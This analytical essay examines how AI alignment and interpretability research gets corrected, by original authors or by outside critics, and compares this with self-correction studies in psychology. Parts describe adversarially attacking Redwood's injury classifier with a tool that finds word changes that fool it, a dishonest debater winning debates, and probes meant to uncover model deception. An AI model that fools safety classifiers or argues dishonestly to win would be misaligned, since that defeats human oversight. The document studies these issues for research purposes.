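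Later work has tested the repair. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game and found that the incentives went wrong in practice, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines one way of making arguments stable, which is to gather several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already said that their protocol cannot check whether the pieces are independent. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced another protocol, with guarantees that hold in the worst case, not just on average. It also returns to the original, stricter aim of making honesty a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. Six years after Barnes and Christiano's report, theorists have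 repaired part of the fault, but the experimental evidence is still discouraging.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research took four months to correct its own work. Its researchers wanted to show that adversarial training could make a system almost perfectly reliable. In adversarial training, people look for a model's failures, and the developers then train the model on them. The researchers deliberately chose a simple task, in which a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured.

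*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, May 2022) reported that filtering with a baseline classifier, set to a very cautious threshold, cut the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% before any adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered the share to 0.002%, a difference too small to measure reliably, but it made failures harder to find deliberately. Contractors using an editing tool that suggested the word changes most likely to fool the classifier needed 26 minutes per failure instead of 13. The paper also said that in an informal experiment the tool had made people ten times as productive at finding failures.

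Oliver Habryka asked in a comment on the first announcement whether the project had worked, since it had only doubled the effort needed to break the classifier. A team member replied that they had made some real progress but had hoped for more. In September, Daniel Ziegler (dmz), the paper's first author, published a follow-up that conceded much more and thanked Habryka, among others, for feedback on it. "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished," he wrote. The team also put a notice of the correction at the top of the original post.

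Some of the new results in the follow-up were embarrassing. One researcher spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The classifier had also largely failed to learn from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of one validation set of them as harmless, although most examples of that kind contained injuries.

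In the final conference paper, Ziegler and colleagues also lowered the speedup they claimed for the tool from ten times to between 1.5 and 1.7 times. They timed contractors, who took 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it against the baseline classifier, and 26 and 44 minutes against the adversarially trained one. The team still guessed that the tool helped more with the worst failures, but had not measured this. The conference abstract leaves out the fall from 2.4% to 0.003%.

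dmz did not think the project had shown that adversarial training doesn't work, because the team had made too many avoidable mistakes. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could use the same tactic over and over. It had also told them to get the classifier's score as low as possible, which produced borderline injuries rather than gruesome ones. He suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. An outsider with the published data might have guessed at that, but would have had trouble knowing how the contractors worked from day to day. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a computer can score automatically, and kept its faith in adversarial training.

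### Ghost grads

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes informal monthly notes and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The January notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), recommended a technique called ghost grads for training SAEs. During training, some of an SAE's units stop responding to any input. These dead units waste computing power, and in very large SAEs more than half of the units can be dead.

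Ghost grads is a method for reviving dead units in an SAE. At each training step, the program measures what the SAE failed to reconstruct and uses only the dead units to predict it. It then adds their prediction error to the training loss, which pushes the dead units towards something useful. This roughly doubles the computation required. The team said ghost grads worked "significantly better" than its previous method of resetting dead units.

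A month later, Anthropic reported a bug in its code for ghost grads. For an initial stretch of training, the code had treated every unit as dead and so applied ghost grads to all of them. When the team fixed the bug, the results got worse. Ghost grads had been a big improvement on single-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones, and the team said it did not understand well when or why the technique helped.

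By March, Anthropic had fixed other bugs and made other changes to its training, and several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. In April, Anthropic published a new recipe without ghost grads, which had not reduced the training loss. Even without them, fewer than 1% of units were dead at the end of training. Anthropic has since added a line to the January and February notes saying that the team's views have changed and referring readers to the March update. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains a similar notice about an error in an earlier version of the page.

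The reversal took three months. It was quick partly because little depended on the claim, and partly because the team used the trick every day and would otherwise have kept using twice the resources for it. The same February notes describe another idea the team dropped, a different penalty for training SAEs. It gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, often by a wide margin, and a group that looked only at those scores would have announced an improvement, but the resulting units were much harder to interpret.

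### Steering Gemini

Alex Turner helped develop steering vectors on earlier language models, then tried them on Gemini with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, so that adding it to the model's activations made correct answers more likely.

The results looked very good on the first version of Gemini 1.5. The vector raised the score by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by only 4 and LoRA fine-tuning raised it by about 18. After Google updated the model, the vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but the new Gemini was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. Prompting now reached 95%, LoRA did at least as well, and the team ended the project.

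The steering vector was no worse than before, but it had originally beaten prompting because the first model made poor use of prompts. Turner and his colleagues wrote that they might have saved a lot of time if they had realised this sooner. This kind of mistake is hard to guard against, because they had run the right baseline from the beginning and its result was correct for the model they had.

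The team also found that someone had reversed the labels in a second test, of whether a model can spot made-up answers, so wrong answers counted as right. The vector had seemed to help on this test, where the score had risen in one case from 25% to 56%. After reading through the questions in both tests, the team concluded that neither test was very good, so even the real gains might have meant little.

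Turner published all this in 2025, along with a list of checks that would have caught each error. He conceded that Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical of steering, had predicted the outcome better than he had. He also described how much he had wanted to explain away the bad results, and said that it became easier once he admitted he was wrong. He remained hopeful about steering that switches on only in certain situations.

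### MIRI gives up on a research programme

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, began a programme to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align, without relying on the kind of machine learning behind today's systems. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

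Soares did not know why. He listed three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. These have very different implications for anyone considering similar work. One reason for stopping was that the leaders thought advanced AI would arrive before the programme could produce anything useful.

Outsiders could not have established that the programme had failed, or found the fault earlier, because MIRI kept most of the research private. In its statement, MIRI openly acknowledged losing hope in the programme but described no failed experiment or theorem that turned out to be false. Other researchers therefore learned that the programme had failed, but very little about what to avoid.

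After MIRI changed course, some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved to new projects. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had strong support and partly because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors. MIRI's *December 2020 newsletter* (2020) described the change in milder terms, telling supporters of "less concrete progress than we expected" and a decision to scale back. MIRI's leaders had changed their minds about their own approach, but they remained as pessimistic as before about most other groups' proposals.

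### The kinds of fault that insiders caught

Insiders seem best placed to catch bugs, since they have the code and the data and usually need them to work. Anthropic found its coding error within a month of recommending ghost grads, and Turner's team found its reversed labels. Only new readers caught the error in the theorem about debate, although anyone could have checked it in the preprint.

Some teams also found that their own methods failed to scale when they tried them on something larger or more realistic. Ghost grads worked on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. Similarly, a result about debate between debaters with unlimited computing power did not hold for people arguing about icebergs. Both original findings were true in the settings where the researchers first obtained them.

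Weak or missing baselines took longer to discover. Redwood had no proper comparison for its editing tool until it timed people working without the tool, and most of the supposed advantage disappeared. Turner's team had a baseline from the start, but it became hard to beat only with a better model. A simpler method can overtake a published one even if no one made a mistake, and the proponents will notice only if they keep running the comparison after announcing success.

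These teams were worst at noticing, without outside help, when their tone was overstated. Redwood's first paper included all the main numbers, including only a doubling of effort, but Habryka still had to ask whether they amounted to a success. The objection to the prover-estimator paper's title came from Barnes, who had not written the paper. Two examples don't prove much, but more seem likely, because a bug eventually gets in the way of a team's own work, while an overly optimistic summary mostly misleads other people.

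## Corrections that came from outside critics

The next four corrections all come from interpretability. In each case, people who had not built the method took the same kind of measurement as its proponents and got similar numbers, but argued that the proponents had misinterpreted the numbers. None of the corrections depended on finding a bug.

### Contrast-consistent search

A language model can hold information that its output does not reflect, for example when the output repeats a common misconception or deceives the user. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for extracting that information. CCS trains a linear probe to separate what a model represents as true from what it represents as false. The method was attractive because it needs no labelled answers, and people can only label what they know.

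The method starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for both. Subtracting the average of each group and rescaling removes most of the trace of the final word. The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises this loss, summed over all the questions:

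L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises it for giving both texts a substantial probability. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model other than its knowledge to fit this pattern.

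Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can minimize the loss used by contrast-consistent search (CCS). Suppose h is 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and a probe outputs h for the text ending in "Yes" and 1 − h for the text ending in "No". The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability, which is also zero because one of the two probabilities always is. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, and its answer to every question is h.

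A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any set of questions, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of each question reverses the probe's answers on exactly those questions. This leaves the loss unchanged once the formula is corrected for a slight bias towards low probabilities, which Farquhar and colleagues found in the original.

The theorems show that useless probes with a perfect loss exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each method was trained 50 times from different random starting points. On ordinary prompts, the methods did well, as Burns and colleagues had reported. The critics then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end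 of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many CCS probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" every time.

The critics acknowledged that no real dataset looks like that. In a second experiment, each prompt included the opinion of someone named Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This test still somewhat favored Alice's opinion, because the prompt told the model that everyone always copies her answers. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated herself emphatically.

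The third experiment is more worrying. The task was to classify texts by topic, and every prompt contained the same general description of Alice's views, which were unusual only about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her view of companies but did fairly well on all the other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so a user without labels could not have known which kind they had.

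Burns and colleagues had published some of the evidence against their own explanation. Their paper included a simpler method, which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Another outsider, Emmons, pointed out in 2023 that this method worked 97–98% as well as CCS, so CCS's accuracy probably came mostly from the paired texts and little from the loss. The criticisms removed the reason for expecting CCS to find knowledge, though the original accuracy figures still stand. Proponents can't easily dispute this, since anyone can check the first theorem in two lines.

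The correction took about a year. The critics needed only the published method, public datasets and T5, a model with open weights. Because they worked at Google, they could also repeat the tests on Chinchilla. The underlying problem is still open in 2026, and Chen and colleagues consider it one of the problems that are hard to check.

### Causal tracing and model editing

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must have stored that fact somewhere in its weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where.

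1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject, "Space Needle". In one example, the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Run it with the noise a third time, but copy the saved activations back in at one place. The tracing effect is the amount of probability that returns.

The effect was largest, on average, in the middle layers, while the model was processing the last token of the subject. It was concentrated in the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The team then built ROME, an editing method that changes a single weight matrix in one such module. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model also suggested sights in Rome when asked what was near the tower. The team presented successful edits as a check on the tracing, since an edit should work best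 where the fact is stored.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (January 2023), which came eleven months after the ROME paper first appeared, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that assumption one fact at a time. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at nine of the layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

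At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they look. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's low score. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other measures of success, another dataset, another model and ordinary fine-tuning in place of ROME. They also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, by making the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing then explained about three percentage points more of the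 variation, which was its best result.

Meng and colleagues had themselves compared tracing with editing across layers, but only after averaging over many facts. Middle layers tend to have large tracing effects, and edits there tend to work, so the averages suggested a connection. The connection disappeared only when someone looked at individual facts.

The critics still thought causal tracing had correctly shown the importance of the subject's last token, but they concluded that it answers a different question from the one someone editing a model asks. They thanked Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them, so the exchange was not hostile.

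ROME's proponents came closest to answering Hase a year later, in a paper applying the method to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) cited Hase's result as a further reason to try edits at every layer instead of relying on tracing. They confirmed that ROME works across a wide range of early and middle layers, but maintained that location matters. For two of the three matrices they edited, performance dropped after about layer 43, and edits to the third generalised poorly in the early layers. Both patterns broadly matched their tracing results.

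The two findings are compatible because Sen Sharma and colleagues were again reporting averages over many facts. Tracing can roughly indicate which region of a model to edit without showing where a particular fact is easiest to change. Neither side described this as a concession, and the ROME project's web page, which advertises a follow-up method at the top, does not mention the criticism.

That follow-up was MEMIT. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* to make up to 10,000 edits at once. They again chose the layers by causal tracing, three months before Hase's paper appeared. The proponents also supplied much of what the critics needed, including the dataset of facts. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Hase and colleagues built their code on MEMIT's.

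Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, though some now check the choice. In September 2026, *Circuit-Diff* reported picking layers 3 to 10 of a Gemma model this way, then comparing eight candidate ranges of layers on 1,000 edits each, which directly tests whether tracing had picked good layers to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines the reverse question of whether a successful edit is evidence of where a model represents a concept such as truthfulness.

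### The dispute over subspace patching

Ten months after Hase's paper, a criticism of a different method suggested why edits might work in the wrong place. Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and sees how the output changes. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which patches along a single direction in the activations instead of replacing them all. DAS uses training to find a direction along which patching changes the output in the intended way. If it finds one, it is natural to conclude that the model represents the relevant information along that direction.

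In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that the conclusion does not follow. If v is a unit vector along the direction, and p_A and p_B are the positions of inputs A and B along it, patching from A into B changes B's activations by (p_A − p_B)v. This changes the output only if the inputs differ along v and moving along v affects the output. But v can combine two unrelated directions, one along which the inputs differ and another that affects the output.

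Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second plus the third. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first varies with x but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly even though it leaves the third unit, which carries the signal, unchanged.

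To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands milk to somebody, so the right next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small predicts that name and had found no significant role for the MLP module in layer 8, but DAS still found a direction there. The table compares that direction with one in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

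| What the researchers patched | Drop in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP module | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP module | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the module's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the corresponding part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

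Patching the whole module did not reduce the model's preference, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed one part of the direction, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, and they accepted it as genuine. They warned about where and how to use DAS but did not reject the method.

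They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit. An edit could therefore work by activating an unused pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain Hase's result.

The developers of DAS replied within about two months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and got almost the same numbers, with 4% of answers changing for the MLP module and 70% for the residual stream. They agreed that such directions would be common in MLP modules but rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the directions reflect how a network's activations vary, and that a good method should find them.

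They then used the small network as a counterexample. Everyone agrees that the third unit is the right answer, but it too has a part that cannot affect the output. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the right answer would fail the critics' own test.

This counterexample is weaker than it seems. The output is 1.8 only because the trimmed direction was left shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5, and the third unit passes the test. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and trimming any direction that affects it leaves the same direction. The small network therefore shows how the problem could arise, but not whether the test detects it.

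Wu, Geiger and colleagues made a stronger case about measurement. They considered a patch that changes 4% of answers a failure to find anything, and noted that they had seen figures around 85% in other work. They also objected to measuring the drop in preference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same.

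Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so three patches of this size would be enough to change the answer. GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. The patch in the MLP module rarely changes the answer, but it has a real effect, cutting those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1.

The reply also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, where the critics had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer. This objection seems right, and it weakens the experimental support for the explanation of Hase's result, but not the mathematical link between patches and edits.

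The two sides agreed about the numbers but disagreed about whether a pathway that a model doesn't normally use should count as part of its workings. Makelov and colleagues thought it implausible that so many modules would contain real representations that exactly cancel out. They had also conceded that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because describing the hidden units in rotated coordinates swaps the faithful direction and the illusory one. More measurements of the same kind cannot settle whether such a pathway should count, and the question remains open in 2026.

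The criticism appeared within a year of DAS, first as a blog post and then as a paper. It relied on GPT-2's public weights and, above all, on the earlier account of how the model does the task. Without that account, nobody would have known that the MLP module was the wrong place to look. Both sides released their code, and the proponents cited the critics' code when they objected to the factual recall experiment. The two sides later switched roles. Nanda's team became one of the main proponents of SAEs, and Wu and Arora, who had defended DAS, led the *AxBench* study, which found SAEs poor at steering.

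### Interpretability scores on random networks

An SAE can have too many latents for people to describe by hand, so developers use language models. One model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description. To test the description, a model reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the latent was active on those tokens. A high score suggests that the latent has a recognisable meaning.

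Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how SAEs would score on a language model that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions of the test, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In others, they used the untrained models that Pythia's developers had released. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

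For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions, which helps explain why SAE developers had not seen the problem. Anthropic researchers had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023, and the scores had clearly separated the trained network from the random one.

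Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A latent that fires only on the word "because" is very easy to describe, so it scores well without showing that the network has learned anything. The critics argued that these average scores cannot show that SAEs learn something from trained models, but stressed that they were not claiming SAEs learn nothing from them.

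SAE researchers mostly accepted the result and argued about what it meant. Early discussion used the slogan "SAEs can interpret random transformers", which is stronger than the published paper's title. One SAE researcher commented under *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, whose title refers to a brain-scan study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. He reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the findings valid but partly a product of the scoring software. He added that the sampled latents from random networks in the paper's appendix all responded to single tokens, and called the paper a valid contribution.

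The software came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which claimed on releasing it that open models could write and score descriptions "reasonably well". It cut the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents from around $200,000 to $1,300. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, EleutherAI later acknowledged that such scores confuse the quality of a description with the interpretability of the latent, and proposed measures that need no description. Two of its researchers, Paulo and Belrose (2026), reported a further problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and in one large example only 30% of the features were the same.

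Heap's correction came a little over a year after Anthropic's reassuring check, and the critics needed only public models and code. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues went further by randomising parts of the SAE and leaving the language model unchanged. SAEs whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behaviour. By these numbers, a good automatic score is weak evidence that an SAE works well.

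### The faults that outsiders caught

CCS and the SAE scores both lacked an adequate control. Burns and colleagues had not checked whether a meaningless feature would satisfy their loss as well as knowledge did. Anthropic had compared its scores with those from a random network, but only a very small one, and the reassuring result did not hold for larger models.

Causal tracing did find places that matter for recalling facts, and ROME did change facts. The proponents' mistake was not checking, fact by fact, whether the tracing results predicted how well the edits worked. In the dispute over DAS, critics say the method gets the right output for the wrong reason, and its developers still deny that this is a fault.

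The teams that corrected themselves had usually noticed a problem, such as a dishonest debater who kept winning or a steering vector that a better model had outperformed. The methods that outsiders corrected appeared to work. CCS classified film reviews, ROME edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and sparse autoencoder latents had sensible descriptions. Outside critics found the faults by building cases in which the method should have failed but didn't.

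The critics also made mistakes, which the researchers they criticised quickly found. The DAS developers spotted that Makelov and colleagues had tested directions on the same facts used to train them, and SAE researchers noticed that many of the latents in random networks were just single-word features.

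## What proponents and outsiders each have that the other lacks

Redwood Research's team knew its injury classifier better than any outsider could, but the team admitted how far the project had fallen short only after a reader asked whether it had succeeded. Cases like this suggest that research needs both proponents and outside critics.

1. Proponents know more about their method than anyone else, including where it is weak and what happened in the runs they never published.
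2. They also have reasons not to look for faults, and reasons not to report the ones they find.
3. Outside critics know less about the method but don't have those reasons.
4. Therefore neither can do the other's job.

The alignment cases are too few to test this, so the best evidence comes from studies of other sciences, mostly psychology.

### What only the proponents know

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to say publicly that they no longer trusted one of their own findings. The fault had to be the author's own, so failed replications by other people didn't qualify. The organisers received 13 statements, about papers that together had been cited more than 1,500 times. In seven, the authors admitted to p-hacking, which typically means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting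 the one that gives the desired result.

Christopher Chabris, for example, co-wrote a paper on whether chess masters rely more on the right half of the brain to recognise positions. Nobody could have learned from reading the paper that he and his co-author had tried several rules for throwing out odd trials and kept an uncommon one that supported their hypothesis.

Researchers also hold results that they never publish. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* reports a survey in which 874 people had tried to repeat one of their own published studies. At least one attempt had failed for 373 of them, and only 36% of the 874 had published their latest attempt. Outsiders often can't get even the data behind published results. *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* reports that the project team asked for the raw data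 from 25 studies and received it for seven.

However, proponents can share much of this knowledge by publishing their data and code. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine did so for a paper reporting that women prefer more attractive make-up when their testosterone is high. A colleague who wanted to use the material in a workshop noticed a flaw in the statistical model. With the flaw fixed, the key effect was no longer significant, and Jones and DeBruine asked the journal to retract the paper. The colleague needed no inside knowledge, and neither did most of the outside critics in alignment, who had public models and code.

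Some of what looks like expertise may also be bias. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* reviewed 70 attempts to repeat experiments in which subtle cues supposedly change people's behaviour. Twelve of the 18 attempts with an original author on the team succeeded. None of the other 52 did, a pattern also reported in Times Higher Education's *Reproducibility in psychology ‘hinges on author role in replication’*. Either the original authors know how to run a delicate experiment, or they steer it, perhaps unintentionally, towards the result they expect.

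Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested whether expert advice makes replications more successful. They took ten replications whose designs the original authors had objected to in advance, revised the designs with expert reviewers, and had several laboratories run both versions. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.05 with the revised designs and 0.04 with the unrevised ones, so the expert advice made almost no difference. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, found that more eminent scientists were no better at reproducing results across 100 attempts to replicate five studies.

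In psychology, proponents' private knowledge seems more useful for exposing weak findings than for defending them. Alignment may be different, since Google DeepMind's team got better results from its SAEs than a critic using only the public versions would have.

### Why proponents may not look

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to criticise their own arguments without realising the arguments were theirs. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems online and wrote down a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again with another participant's answer and reason, and could change their own answer. But on one problem, the researchers misreported the participant's earlier answer and presented the real answer and reason as someone else's.

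Of the 47% of participants who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than for right ones (41%). A second experiment, with 174 people, gave nearly the same figures. This time the researchers asked for a quick, intuitive answer and then for a reason, to see whether finding a reason would make people think again. Only 17% of those whose first answer was wrong changed it, compared with 13% of those whose first answer was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

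Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the analysis left out everyone who spotted the trick. They tended to do well on the problems, so some of those who missed it may not have been paying attention.

Participants who fell for the trick thought they had given a different answer, so they were judging an argument they disagreed with. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement explains much of the result, because people examine an argument closely when they dislike its conclusion and barely examine it when they like it, whoever wrote it. If they are right, an outsider who hopes a method works may be almost as lenient as its inventor, which complicates the argument about two roles. The experiments also suggest that a sceptical reader rejects many sound arguments.

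In a statement for the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Richard Lucas described the same habit in his own research. He had excluded some participants because they seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still found that explanation compelling, but admitted that he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as he wanted.

The best argument for self-correction is that proponents have to keep using their methods, as Anthropic's team did with ghost grads, so they have a reason to fix problems that get in their way. But they have little reason to question a weak baseline that makes the method look good.

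### Why proponents may not tell

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists, nearly all in Europe or the United States, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. The survey asked these scientists about the case for which they felt most responsible, and the loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of those cases. The admission usually appeared in a later paper, a talk or a social media post, with no link to the original article.

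Of the respondents who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough to say anything, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% were afraid of hurting their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% worried about how other people would react. Respondents could give more than one reason.

Proponents may even benefit from reporting their own errors. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) tracked citations to 45,039 unretracted, mostly earlier papers by the authors behind 667 retracted ones. They matched these with papers from the same field and year whose citations had followed the same course up to the retraction. The earlier papers had no measurable loss of citations when the authors had reported the problem themselves. Otherwise, they received 6.9% fewer citations a year than the matched papers, and 12.5% fewer after five years or more.

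The penalty adds up because an author in the sample had about 26 earlier papers. Together, those papers lost 2.36 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.88 that the retracted paper lost.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes authors report may mostly be innocent, in which case readers are forgiving the mistake rather than rewarding the honesty. "Self-reported" also means only that the authors told the journal, so Jones and DeBruine would presumably count as self-reporting even though a colleague found their error.

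*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) compared the reputational harm that scientists fear for themselves with the harm they would inflict on others. The 281 participants, all published scientists, imagined that an independent laboratory had failed to repeat either their own finding or someone else's. In the imagined case, the scientist who had reported the finding either admitted being wrong or stood by it. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5.

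| Whose finding failed | Author admits being wrong | Author stands by the finding | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.87 |
| Another scientist's | 2.09 | 2.38 | 2.24 |

People expected others to judge them more harshly than they judged others. They thought better of someone else who admitted the error, but did not expect that admitting it themselves would help much. Scientists may be less forgiving than these results suggest, though. People rating their own case had to guess what other scientists would think, while people rating someone else's case reported their own opinion and may have overstated how forgiving they are.

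Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults about an imaginary researcher who fails to repeat their own result. Publishing the failure improved people's opinion of the researcher's ethics by 0.44 standard deviations, while dismissing it lowered their opinion by 0.29. In a smaller survey, 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, but they also thought a scientist with exciting, uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring, reliable results. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* argues that some of the fear about reputation may be justified, and the American adults thought slightly less of a researcher when another team failed to repeat the result.

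These studies show that it is better to own up than to deny a fault or have someone else report it. But most researchers who doubt a finding can also say nothing, which does them no harm unless somebody finds out. I think this explains how candour can be well rewarded and still rare.

### What outside critics gain

Critics who have no method to defend may still want to build a reputation. *Keep your enemies close* complains that behavioural scientists often do research to "score points" and don't engage with their opponents' best arguments. Other critics have a competing method, as the *AxBench* team did when it compared SAEs with its own steering method. The third premise is therefore too generous to outsiders, who have no reason to hide a fault but may have a reason to exaggerate it.

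Many potential critics never attempt a replication. In the biomedical survey, 43% of respondents had never tried to repeat someone else's study, and a quarter of those who had tried did not plan to publish the attempt. Outsiders still do most published replications. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* examined 177 replication studies and found that only 9% shared an author with the original, while 66% reported no contact with the original team.

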